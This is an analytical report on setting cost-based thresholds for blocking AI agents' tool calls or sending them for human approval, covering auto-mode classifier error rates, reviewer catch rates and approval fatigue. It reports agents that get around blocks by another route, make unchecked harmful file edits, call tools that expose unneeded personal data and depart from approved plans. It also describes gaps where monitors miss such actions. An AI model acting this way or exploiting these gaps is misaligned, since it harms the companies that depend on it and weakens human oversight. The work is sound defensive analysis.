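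The hardest objection to answer concerns extreme losses. Suppose the team adds a hypothetical disaster that would cost $20 million and happen once in 1,000 years. This raises the average yearly loss by $20,000, which is more than the database agent's ordinary deletions cost in a year. If the true rate is once in 100 years, the disaster adds $200,000. The team can't use logs or tests to tell those two rates apart, so the average depends mostly on a number that nobody can check. The team can report such a disaster separately, stating how much it would cost and what would have to go wrong, and decide whether the company could survive it.

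Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own model. Insurers have no closed claims for losses caused by agents, so the researchers based their severities on scenarios drawn from public incidents. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels that the model's rules assigned, which supports the rules but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The researchers offer their results as evidence about which policies work better than others, not as final insurance rates.

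### How many companies calculate losses this way

The method has official support in the United States. Quinn and colleagues' report is part of a NIST series on cybersecurity and business risk. According to Kovrr's *Quantified Cyber Risk Through an ERM Lens in NIST IR 8286*, the main document in that series states a preference for quantitative methods and includes a loss exceedance curve. FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* adds that drafts in the series refer to Monte Carlo simulation.

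The most recent survey, the FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report*, covered 400 people in April 2026. It found that 27% of their organisations use FAIR or something close to it, and another 31% plan to. Only 16% regularly use loss data to manage cyber risk, while 65% use network logs and similar technical records. Some firms that use FAIR may therefore have little record of what past incidents cost them.

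Even 27% is probably too high for companies in general. The survey excluded firms with fewer than 1,000 employees and people who reported no ability to manage cyber risk. About half the firms surveyed had revenue of at least $5 billion. The institute promotes FAIR, and two security companies sponsored the work.

The reported growth is doubtful as well. The FAIR Institute's *2025 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* put the share of respondents using or planning to use FAIR at nearly 45%, and the 2026 edition reports a rise to 58%. Over the same year, the share who rated their own programme's maturity as "very high" fell from 43% to 11%. The institute calls this a realistic recalibration, but so large a fall suggests the two surveys reached different kinds of company. The institute also concedes, in *Why Cyber Risk Quantification Is Essential in Today's Risk Landscape*, that many organisations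 still rely on qualitative assessments.

Companies that do calculate losses may not use the figures to decide what software can do. Gartner's *Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ)* surveyed 227 technology leaders in 2023 who had adopted quantification or planned to, and the most common uses were cyber insurance and compliance reporting. None of the reported results from these surveys covers agents' tool calls, and no company appears to have published the loss model it uses for its own agents.

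## Setting the threshold for automatic blocking

A loss estimate can also help decide whether a call should run. The system needs a probability that the call is erroneous, which usually comes from a risk score that a program or a second model assigns. The system blocks every call whose probability of error exceeds a threshold set by the team.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a call has probability *p* of being erroneous. An error would cost *L* (the severity) and stopping a correct call would cost *B* (the cost of a false block). Letting the call run costs *pL* on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average, because a false block happens only if the call was correct. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

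*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

threshold = *B* / (*B* + *L*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule, in which all four outcomes can have a cost. The version above assumes that running a correct call and stopping an erroneous one cost nothing. If someone has to spend ten minutes on each erroneous call the system stops, the team subtracts the cost of that time from *L*.

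For the invented payment agent, an average error costs $900. If a false block costs $20, the threshold is 20/920, or 2.2%. For the invented database agent, a wrong deletion of the live database costs $89,000. If a false block costs $50, the threshold is 50/89,050, or 0.056% (about 1 in 1,800).

Both thresholds are so low that most of the calls they stop could be correct. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably genuine. Standard classifiers choose the more likely answer, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. That threshold would be right for an agent's calls only if blocking a correct call cost as much as allowing a wrong one.

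An ordinary payment is still well below the threshold. The payment agent gets 1 payment in 2,000 wrong, so the expected loss is 45 cents, too little to justify spending $20 to avoid it. But if the supplier's name resembles another's and the agent picks the wrong one a quarter of the time, the expected loss is $225, while blocking the payment costs $15.

### Why tools need different thresholds

If the company used the database threshold for payments, it would block a payment with a 0.1% risk of error, spending about $20 to avoid an expected loss of 90 cents. If it used the payment threshold for deletions, it would allow a live-database deletion with a 1% risk of error, accepting an expected loss of $890 to avoid a false block that costs $50.

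One tool may also need several thresholds. If wrongly deleting a test table costs $100 and a false block still costs $50, the threshold is 33%, about 600 times the threshold for the live database. The system therefore has to check the call's target as well as the tool's name. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) summarises a paper written with Zadrozny on this general problem, where costs and probabilities both differ from case to case and have to be estimated.

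### What a false block costs

The $20 for a blocked payment might be $10 for 15 minutes of a clerk's time plus a 10% chance of a $100 late fee. The $50 for a blocked deletion might pay for half an hour of an engineer's time. These figures are invented, but a team can find real ones by following a few blocked calls until someone completes the task.

Part of the cost of blocking a legitimate transaction may grow with its size. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a genuine charge costs the bank $20 for annoying the customer, plus the 2% of the charge it would have earned. The table shows how much this matters for the payment agent. The last column adds an invented delay cost of 1% of the payment to the fixed $20.

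| Payment | Loss from an error | Threshold if a false block costs $20 | Threshold if it costs $20 plus 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $330 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| $2,000 | $900 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| $20,000 | $6,300 | 0.32% | 3.4% |
| $200,000 | $60,300 | 0.033% | 3.2% |

With a fixed cost of $20, the threshold for a $200,000 payment is lower than the agent's average error rate of 0.05%, so the system would block such payments even without a sign of a problem. With the extra 1%, the threshold never falls much below 3%.

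Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In one published set of loan costs, refusing a good customer costs a bank 1 unit, because it misses a profit, and refusing a bad one costs nothing. But the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. A team would make a similar mistake if it counted an early-payment discount twice, as a loss from a false block and as a gain from a correct payment.

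The harm from a false block can depend on how many blocks came before it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and a single false block usually just makes the agent retry once. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the session instead. A third false block in a row could therefore lose a night's work, and it is more likely than average because the agent may keep retrying the same step.

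A block may also fail to prevent the loss, because the agent can reach the same result another way. If the agent gets around half of the blocks on wrong payments, blocking saves an average of $450 per wrong payment instead of $900, and the payment threshold rises from 2.2% to 4.3%.

### When to prohibit a call outright

A fixed prohibition is better than a score when the threshold is too low to check. By the rule of three, a team would need to review more than 5,000 allowed deletions without finding an error to show that the error rate is below 0.056%. At three deletions a week, that would take 34 years.

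Prohibition is also better when the agent has little legitimate need for the call. Suppose the database agent would correctly delete the live database or a large part of it 12 times a year. At $50 for each correct call blocked, prohibiting all such deletions would cost $600 a year and prevent an average yearly loss of $17,800. The prohibition would be worthwhile as long as the agent had fewer than about 356 correct deletions to make each year.

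Companies already combine prohibitions with automatic judgement. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, gives two examples. Engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro prohibit recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. An engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

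Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions such as sending code or secrets outside the company. The classifier (the model that reviews the calls) should never approve these actions, even if the user asks for them, and administrators can add their own hard denies. The classifier could still fail to recognise such an action. Removing the delete permission from the agent's login prevents it from deleting anything, whether or not the classifier recognises the attempt.

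### Why agents call too many tools

*OverAct* uses the same cost ratio to explain why agents look up more personal data than a request requires. The agent can leave out a tool it needs, at cost *c*⁻, or call one it doesn't need, at cost *c*⁺. It should call a tool when the probability that the task needs it is above

*c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺) = 1 / (1 + *r*), where *r* = *c*⁻/*c*⁺

If leaving out a necessary tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call (*r* = 9), the threshold is a 10% chance that the tool is necessary. The agent will therefore call a tool that has an 85% chance of being unnecessary. A model that learns to avoid incomplete answers may behave as though *r* is high, while the company pays for the extra calls.

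The benchmark contains 720 requests in eight fields, including banking and health care, and each request has a minimal set of tools. All seven models tested called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 to 2.39 times the minimum. They stayed close to the minimum when requests were precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when requests were vague. More random sampling made no detectable difference. This pattern fits the threshold explanation, because a vague request makes more tools look possibly relevant.

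This explanation is an interpretation that *OverAct* developed after the results were in, and the paper doesn't claim that models calculate such a threshold. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 12% wanted and 71% unwanted.

The experiments with remedies are useful even if the explanation is wrong. When the models had to justify each planned call, they accessed 9% more personal data, apparently because giving a reason made them more likely to go ahead. Removing unjustified calls before execution cut the excess by 36%, and doing both cut it by 43%, though the agents also left out more of the tools they needed. Designers of a check should therefore be wary of an agent's own reasons for a call. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input.

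### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the two stages of auto mode's classifier. A quick filter first decides whether to block each call, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags a call, the model reasons about it at length and decides again. The model doesn't produce a probability, so there is no numerical threshold, but the instruction to prefer blocking has a similar effect to lowering one.

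| | False blocks in 10,000 real calls | Missed errors in 52 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The cases include only errors that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged afterwards. If the classifier misses unnoticed errors more often, the true miss rate is higher. Anthropic also tuned the quick filter on these cases, so its 6.6% may be optimistic.

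In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

In results Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer themselves. On artificial attacks devised with Apollo Research, a safety company, changes to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for real traffic. It published no new false-block rate with these results, so it's unclear whether the classifier improved or just became stricter. Many users now rely on auto mode by default, since terminal sessions start in it on every plan from version 2.1.283, according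 to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why most blocked calls can be correct

Correct calls far outnumber erroneous ones, so even a false-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocked calls are correct. If 100 calls in a million were bad (an invented rate), a check with auto mode's March rates would catch 83 of them and wrongly block about 4,000 correct calls. Only about one blocked call in 49 would be bad.

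The check is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the false blocks:

83 × *L* > 4,000 × *B*

That requires *L* to be more than about 48 times *B*. This multiple depends far more on the rate of bad calls than on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is 9% instead of 17%, the multiple becomes 44, and if it is 30%, the multiple becomes 57.

| Bad calls in a million | Caught | Wrongly blocked | *L* must exceed |
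|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | About 4,000 | 482 × *B* |
| 100 | 83 | About 4,000 | 48 × *B* |
| 500 | 415 | About 4,000 | 10 × *B* |

In the payment example, *L* is 45 times *B*, so the check would lose a little money if 100 calls in a million were bad. The payment agent's rate is higher, at 500 in a million (1 in 2,000). Over a year of 120,000 payments, the check would catch about 50 of the 60 wrong ones, saving $44,800, and block about 480 correct ones, costing $9,600. The company would gain about $35,000 if a classifier built for programmers' commands performed as well on payments, which is doubtful without a test.

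The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic would add the second stage even though doing so misses more errors. In a million calls with 100 bad ones, the quick filter alone would catch about ten more errors than both stages together, but it would wrongly block 81,000 more correct calls. That trade would be worthwhile only if an error cost at least about 7,800 times as much as a false block, and even the database agent's deletions cost only 1,780 times as much.

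### An independent test with ambiguous requests

University researchers who tested auto mode found a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that make the user's aim clear but often leave the exact target, scope or risk unclear. In a typical prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds jobs with similar names. The agents attempted 253 actions that would change something.

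| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the calls | Employees' real work | Prompts designed to test the limits of consent |
| Missed errors | 17% of 52 | 81.0% of 142 |
| False blocks | 0.4% of 10,000 | 19.8% of 111 |

The check let through 17% of the noticed accidents in real work, and 81% of errors when the permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately close together. Ji and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable and don't contradict each other.

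Part of the 81% also comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without a check, because programmers can usually undo such edits. In the test, some of those files recorded the state of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file instead, and 51 harmful edits went through unchecked. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

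Across all 253 actions, including the unchecked file edits, auto mode let through 74.7% of erroneous actions when the prompt concerned a high-impact system, compared with 88.1% for low-impact systems. But it also blocked 34.8% of correct actions for high-impact systems, compared with 9.2% for low-impact ones. Being stricter where errors do more harm is reasonable, but here the extra strictness prevented few errors.

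The test is limited because it ran each prompt once with one model and relied on another, Claude Opus, to judge which actions were authorised. A person who rechecked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44. The 17% will be too optimistic for a security team whose users often make ambiguous requests such as "clean up the old jobs".

### Giving the check better evidence

Moving a threshold reduces either false blocks or missed errors but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with a program called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records which files the command changes, which sensitive files it reads and which connections it attempts. A model then compares those effects with the user's request, and the program either keeps the result or restores the copy.

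The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but uses a harmless tool, so blocking the safe task is always a false block.

| What the reviewing model sees | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
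| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Given more text, the model rated both dangerous and safe commands as more suspicious. With evidence of what a command had done, it could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Adding that evidence raised the model's cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019.

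Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins. But they used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's own product. They also designed both Caper and this set of tasks. The 1.0% comes from a single false block among 102 twins, and the true rate could be around 5%.

The method suits the database agent, which can try a deletion on an isolated copy. It doesn't suit the payment agent, because a bank transfer takes effect outside the copy, and restoring the copy won't bring the money back. A team could still give a payment check more evidence, such as whether the account number matches the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

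### When scores are not probabilities

The threshold formula requires calibrated risk scores, meaning that calls scored at 5% risk are wrong 5% of the time. Many scores aren't calibrated. For example, Stripe, a payments company, scores card transactions from 0 to 99, but a score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% chance of fraud. Stripe recommends that customers test the score on their own past transactions before choosing a cut-off.

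A score can be calibrated in testing and still be wrong in use. If half the calls in a test set are bad, a classifier learns to expect errors much more often than it will meet them. Elkan gives a correction for this. In terms of odds (the chance that a call is wrong divided by the chance that it is right), it is

corrected odds = scored odds × (real base odds / test base odds)

Suppose such a classifier gives a payment a 90% risk of being an error, which is odds of 9 to 1. The odds of an error were 1 to 1 in the test set, but they are 1 to 1,999 for the payment agent in real use. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 1,999, a risk of about 0.45%, which is well below the 2.2% threshold. The system should block a payment only if its score reaches about 97.8%. The correction assumes that errors are rarer in real use but otherwise look the same.

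When scores are too extreme but still rank calls correctly, Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by experiment. The team tries several cut-offs on calls whose outcomes it knows and adds up the cost of each. The table applies this method, with invented scores, to the payment agent's 20,000 checked payments, which contained 10 errors.

| Block scores of | Errors caught | False blocks | Cost of missed errors | Cost of false blocks | Total |
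|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| 95 or more | 4 | 30 | $5,400 | $600 | $6,000 |
| 80 or more | 7 | 150 | $2,700 | $3,000 | $5,700 |
| 60 or more | 9 | 700 | $900 | $14,000 | $14,900 |

A cut-off of 80 costs the least, but it saves only $300 compared with 95, which is less than the cost of one error. Ten errors are enough for the team to rule out 60, but too few to choose confidently between 80 and 95.

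It should also repeat the exercise for each tool. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that if a model describes the data incorrectly, applying a threshold to its estimates no longer gives the lowest cost, and the best solution depends on the ratio of the costs. A score that works well for payments may therefore work badly for deletions, even with a new threshold.

### The unknown outcomes of blocked calls

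Once a check is running, the log no longer shows what the blocked calls would have done. The team can see that the system blocked 530 payments but not how many of those payments were wrong. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial from auto mode, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But denials could also be common because the classifier blocks calls it should allow.

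The best time to collect outcomes is before the check starts blocking calls. The team can have the check score every call for a few weeks without blocking any, then compare the scores with what happened. The team should do this only where existing controls already limit the loss, because erroneous calls will still go through.

After that, a reviewer can examine a random sample of blocked calls and decide which were correct. The reviewer also needs a sample of allowed calls, because any errors the system missed are among those. The system could let through a random 1% of the small payments it would have blocked and record the results, but it should never do this with deletions of the live database. Five wrong $100 payments would cost $1,650 at $330 each, so the team can budget for the test.

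The missing outcomes also affect retraining. If the team retrains the check only on calls that ran, the training data will contain few of the errors that the old version was good at catching, and the new version may miss them.

### When to reset the threshold

The threshold depends only on *B* and *L*, so it needs to change when either does. If a better backup shortens the database outage from 30 hours to 5 and the other costs stay the same, the loss falls from $89,000 to $39,000 and the threshold rises from 0.056% to 0.13%. A new late fee or a lower recovery rate on wrong payments would also change the calculation.

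A new model or a new kind of task can make the scores inaccurate even if the costs stay the same. The calls just above the threshold are the most informative to check. If the system blocks 500 payments with estimated risks close to 2.2%, about 11 should be wrong. If reviewers find only one, the scores are probably too high, and the team should recalibrate them before changing the threshold. If reviewers find 40, the scores are too low, and the system is probably allowing payments it should block.

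Several blocks in a row on the same task are another warning sign, as are errors that reach the same result through a tool the check doesn't cover. Changing the threshold would not have caught the file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues, for example, because they were made through such a tool.

Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* recommends tracking the false-positive and approval rates alongside fraud, because improving one measure alone tends to worsen the others. A team that counts only the errors it stops will keep finding reasons to lower the threshold, since a lower threshold catches at least as many errors.

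## Deciding which calls need human approval

Asking a person to approve a call is worth the cost only if the call is risky enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for how risky. If the agent asks, the company pays the cost of a review, *c*. If the agent goes ahead, the company loses *L* when the call turns out to be wrong. The agent should therefore ask when its confidence that the call is right falls below

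1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose a review costs the payment agent's company $3 (an invented figure), which pays for about four and a half minutes of a clerk's time. An average error costs $900, so the agent should ask for approval when the risk of error is above 1 in 300, which means it is less than 99.67% confident. Its average risk is 1 in 2,000, so an ordinary payment can go ahead without review.

The rule assumes that the person is always right, because the model defines the correct decision as the one the person would make. The only cost of asking is therefore labour. The rule also needs the agent's confidence to be calibrated, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the cost grows with any bias in that confidence. If the payment agent overestimates its chance of being right by one percentage point, it won't ask until the risk of error reaches 1.33%. At that risk, the expected loss is $12, four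 times the cost of the review.

### How models decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how eight models from four families make this choice. Each model predicted a decision that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a person. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case. The researchers used the way each model's choices changed with this accuracy to calculate its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it passes the case to a person half the time.

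The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would ask more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's. A company that switches models could therefore see approval requests rise or fall sharply even if its own rules stay the same.

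The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Two of the models also took a version of the test in which a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, so the correct threshold was 75%. The table shows how often they made the cheaper choice.

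| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation, the model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including one they had left out of the training. But it had learned to use a stated accuracy figure, but not to estimate its own accuracy. Without a stated figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right only 48% to 68% of the time at the cost ratio of four. The training therefore helps little without a reliable risk estimate, and a team that has one can do the calculation in ordinary code.

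The tests also differ greatly from the payment agent's problem. Its errors cost 300 times as much as a review, whereas the highest ratio in the training was 50. Telling a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99% chance is also harder than telling 80% from 70%. It is safer for the program around the agent to decide which calls need approval, and to treat any requests the agent makes on its own as an extra safeguard.

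### Reviewers who miss errors

A real reviewer stops only some of the erroneous calls. If the reviewer's catch rate is *q*, a review prevents an average loss of *pqL*, where *p* is the probability that the call is wrong. Asking is cheaper than allowing the call when

*pqL* > *c*

An error on a payment of *a* dollars costs 0.3*a* + 300 dollars, so the team can work out how large a payment must be to justify a $3 review. The table uses the payment agent's error rate of 1 in 2,000.

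| Catch rate | Approval pays for itself above |
|---|---|
| 100% | $19,000 |
| 50% | $39,000 |
| 13.6% | $146,000 |
| 5% | $399,000 |

The 50% is invented. The last two rates come from a study of people approving shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and are only illustrative here. A clerk with an invoice to compare may do much better.

A reviewer can also refuse correct calls. Suppose the clerk with the 50% catch rate wrongly refused 5.9% of correct payments, and each wrong refusal cost $20. This would add an average of $1.18 to the cost of each review and raise the break-even amount from $39,000 to about $55,000.

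Approval must also be cheaper than blocking, which costs $20 for each correct payment stopped. The next table gives the average cost of each choice for a $2,000 payment, assuming the reviewer catches half the errors and approves every correct payment.

| Risk of error | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.45 | $3.23 | $19.99 |
| 1% | $9.00 | $7.50 | $19.80 |
| 3% | $27.00 | $16.50 | $19.40 |
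| 25% | $225.00 | $115.50 | $15.00 |

Asking for approval is cheapest when the risk of an error is between about 0.67% and 3.6%. The range widens as the reviewer catches more errors. At a catch rate of 13.6% the range disappears, because blocking becomes the cheaper choice before the risk is high enough to justify a review. For these payments, asking is never the cheapest choice unless the reviewer catches at least 15% of errors. These figures can differ for larger payments if blocking them causes expensive delays.

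The calculation changes again if the reviewer redoes the work instead of approving or refusing it. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies an agent that hands its task to a stronger model, which can also make mistakes. Once the first agent has finished its work, it should hand the task over if its confidence is below the second model's accuracy minus *c*/*L*. The same formula would apply to a clerk who picks the supplier from scratch. If the clerk is right 99.9% of the time, handing over an average payment would increase errors, because the payment agent is right 99.95% of the time.

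### What reviewers catch

The lowest catch rates above come from the study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

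The study also suggests that a person may add little protection behind a classifier. The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. The commands a classifier lets through may often look harmless to people too.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% elsewhere. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer would at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused.

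Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not a random sample, and users chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval on because their work is riskier, which would raise the 6.3% figure even if they reviewed carefully.

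Another experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action stopped an average of 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The rate varied widely by action. Twenty-seven of the 34 refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only four refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight.

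Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since people can welcome a call they didn't ask for. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, which is probably closer to what the payment clerk reviews than shell commands are. But the whole session lasted about 11 minutes, while the clerk has to keep reviewing for months. The same participants refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required, which is the rate of wrong refusals used above.

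A company can measure its own catch rate by planting errors among the approval requests, as long as the system blocks any that the clerk approves. If a clerk catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 37% and 63%, and the break-even payment is between about $31,000 and $53,000. The planted errors should be rare and realistic, because a clerk who expects one every day will be more alert than usual.

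### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's study, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were clicking quickly from the start. But a drop would be expected anyway when nearly every request is harmless. A clerk who reviews 20 ordinary payments a day, for example, would see a wrong one about once in 100 working days.

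Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of payments if 1 in 2,000 were wrong. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

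Some programmers also say they have become less careful about reviewing agents' permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the last two figures are probably too low.

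Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern in records of reviewers' actions. Among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. However, the study did not measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

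The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues. A payment team with the same backlog would pay late fees while its reviews became less thorough.

Uninformative prompts make fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

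Each extra approval request has a cost that the formula leaves out, because tired reviewers catch fewer errors in other calls. Suppose a clerk checks 20 risky payments with an expected loss of $100 each. If the clerk catches 17% of errors, the reviews save $340. If the team adds enough routine payments to lower the catch rate to 5%, the same 20 reviews save only $100, and the clerk has more work.

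Cutting the number of approval requests may not restore attention. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw only ten actions a model had picked out, including all seven that overstepped. This group stopped 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group asked to review all 18 actions. Eight fewer prompts in a short session may have been too small a difference to matter.

### Approval by amount or by reversibility

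A rule that sends every payment above $39,000 to a clerk is easy to write and audit. It works well if every payment has about the same risk of error, because the amount then determines the expected loss. When the risk varies, the rule can skip a payment that is more worth reviewing than one it checks. With a 50% catch rate, reviewing a routine $100,000 payment saves about $7.60 on average. Reviewing a $5,000 payment with a 1% risk of error, perhaps because the supplier has just changed its bank account, saves $9. The rule should also add up payments to the same supplier, or the agent could send $100,000 in three parts without a review.

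Many people already apply a rule based on reversibility. Salerno and colleagues found in a survey that 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. They recommend that prompts say clearly whether the user can undo the action. But reading isn't always safe, because the agent may send what it reads to someone else.

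For the database agent, the expected loss from deleting the live database is high enough to justify human review even if the reviewer misses most wrong deletions. If each review takes $25 of an engineer's time, reviewing the agent's 12 correct and 0.2 wrong deletions a year costs about $300. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong deletions prevents an average loss of about $2,400 a year, and one who catches 50% prevents $8,900. Prohibiting these deletions would cost $600 a year and prevent the full $17,800 loss, so the company should use approval only if it can't do without the agent's deletions.

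Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results. The advice is consistent with those results because even a small chance of catching a very expensive error can justify a few minutes of review. The engineer responsible for a live system should also know more about it than a paid tester does, and the user can keep the classifier running alongside the review.

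Letting users write the rules may not help. A third group in Yan's experiment first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were shown. The group stopped only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%). Yan recruited some of this group later than the other groups, and the difference from the group with the model's help was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the result is a reason to check how people answer before counting an "ask" rule as protection.

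### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users review plans more closely. Part of the difference may come from users rejecting plans that are safe but not what they wanted. A plan shows the reviewer the purpose of the work, which a single command often doesn't.

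For the payment agent, the equivalent is a daily payment list. Suppose the agent submits 20 lists a month with 500 payments on each, and a clerk spends half an hour reviewing each list, at a cost of $20. The reviews cost $400 a month, compared with $30,000 for reviewing all 10,000 payments separately. Wrong payments lose an average of $4,500 a month, so the clerk has to prevent about 9% of this loss to cover the cost of the reviews. Sorting the list so that new accounts and unusual amounts come first would make wrong payments easier to catch.

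An agent may not follow a plan that a user has approved. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different. The system should compare each later call with the plan and ask again if the target, amount or scope has changed. If a user refuses one deletion because the whole approach is wrong, the agent may try another command with the same effect. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest separate ways to reject a step and to reject an approach.

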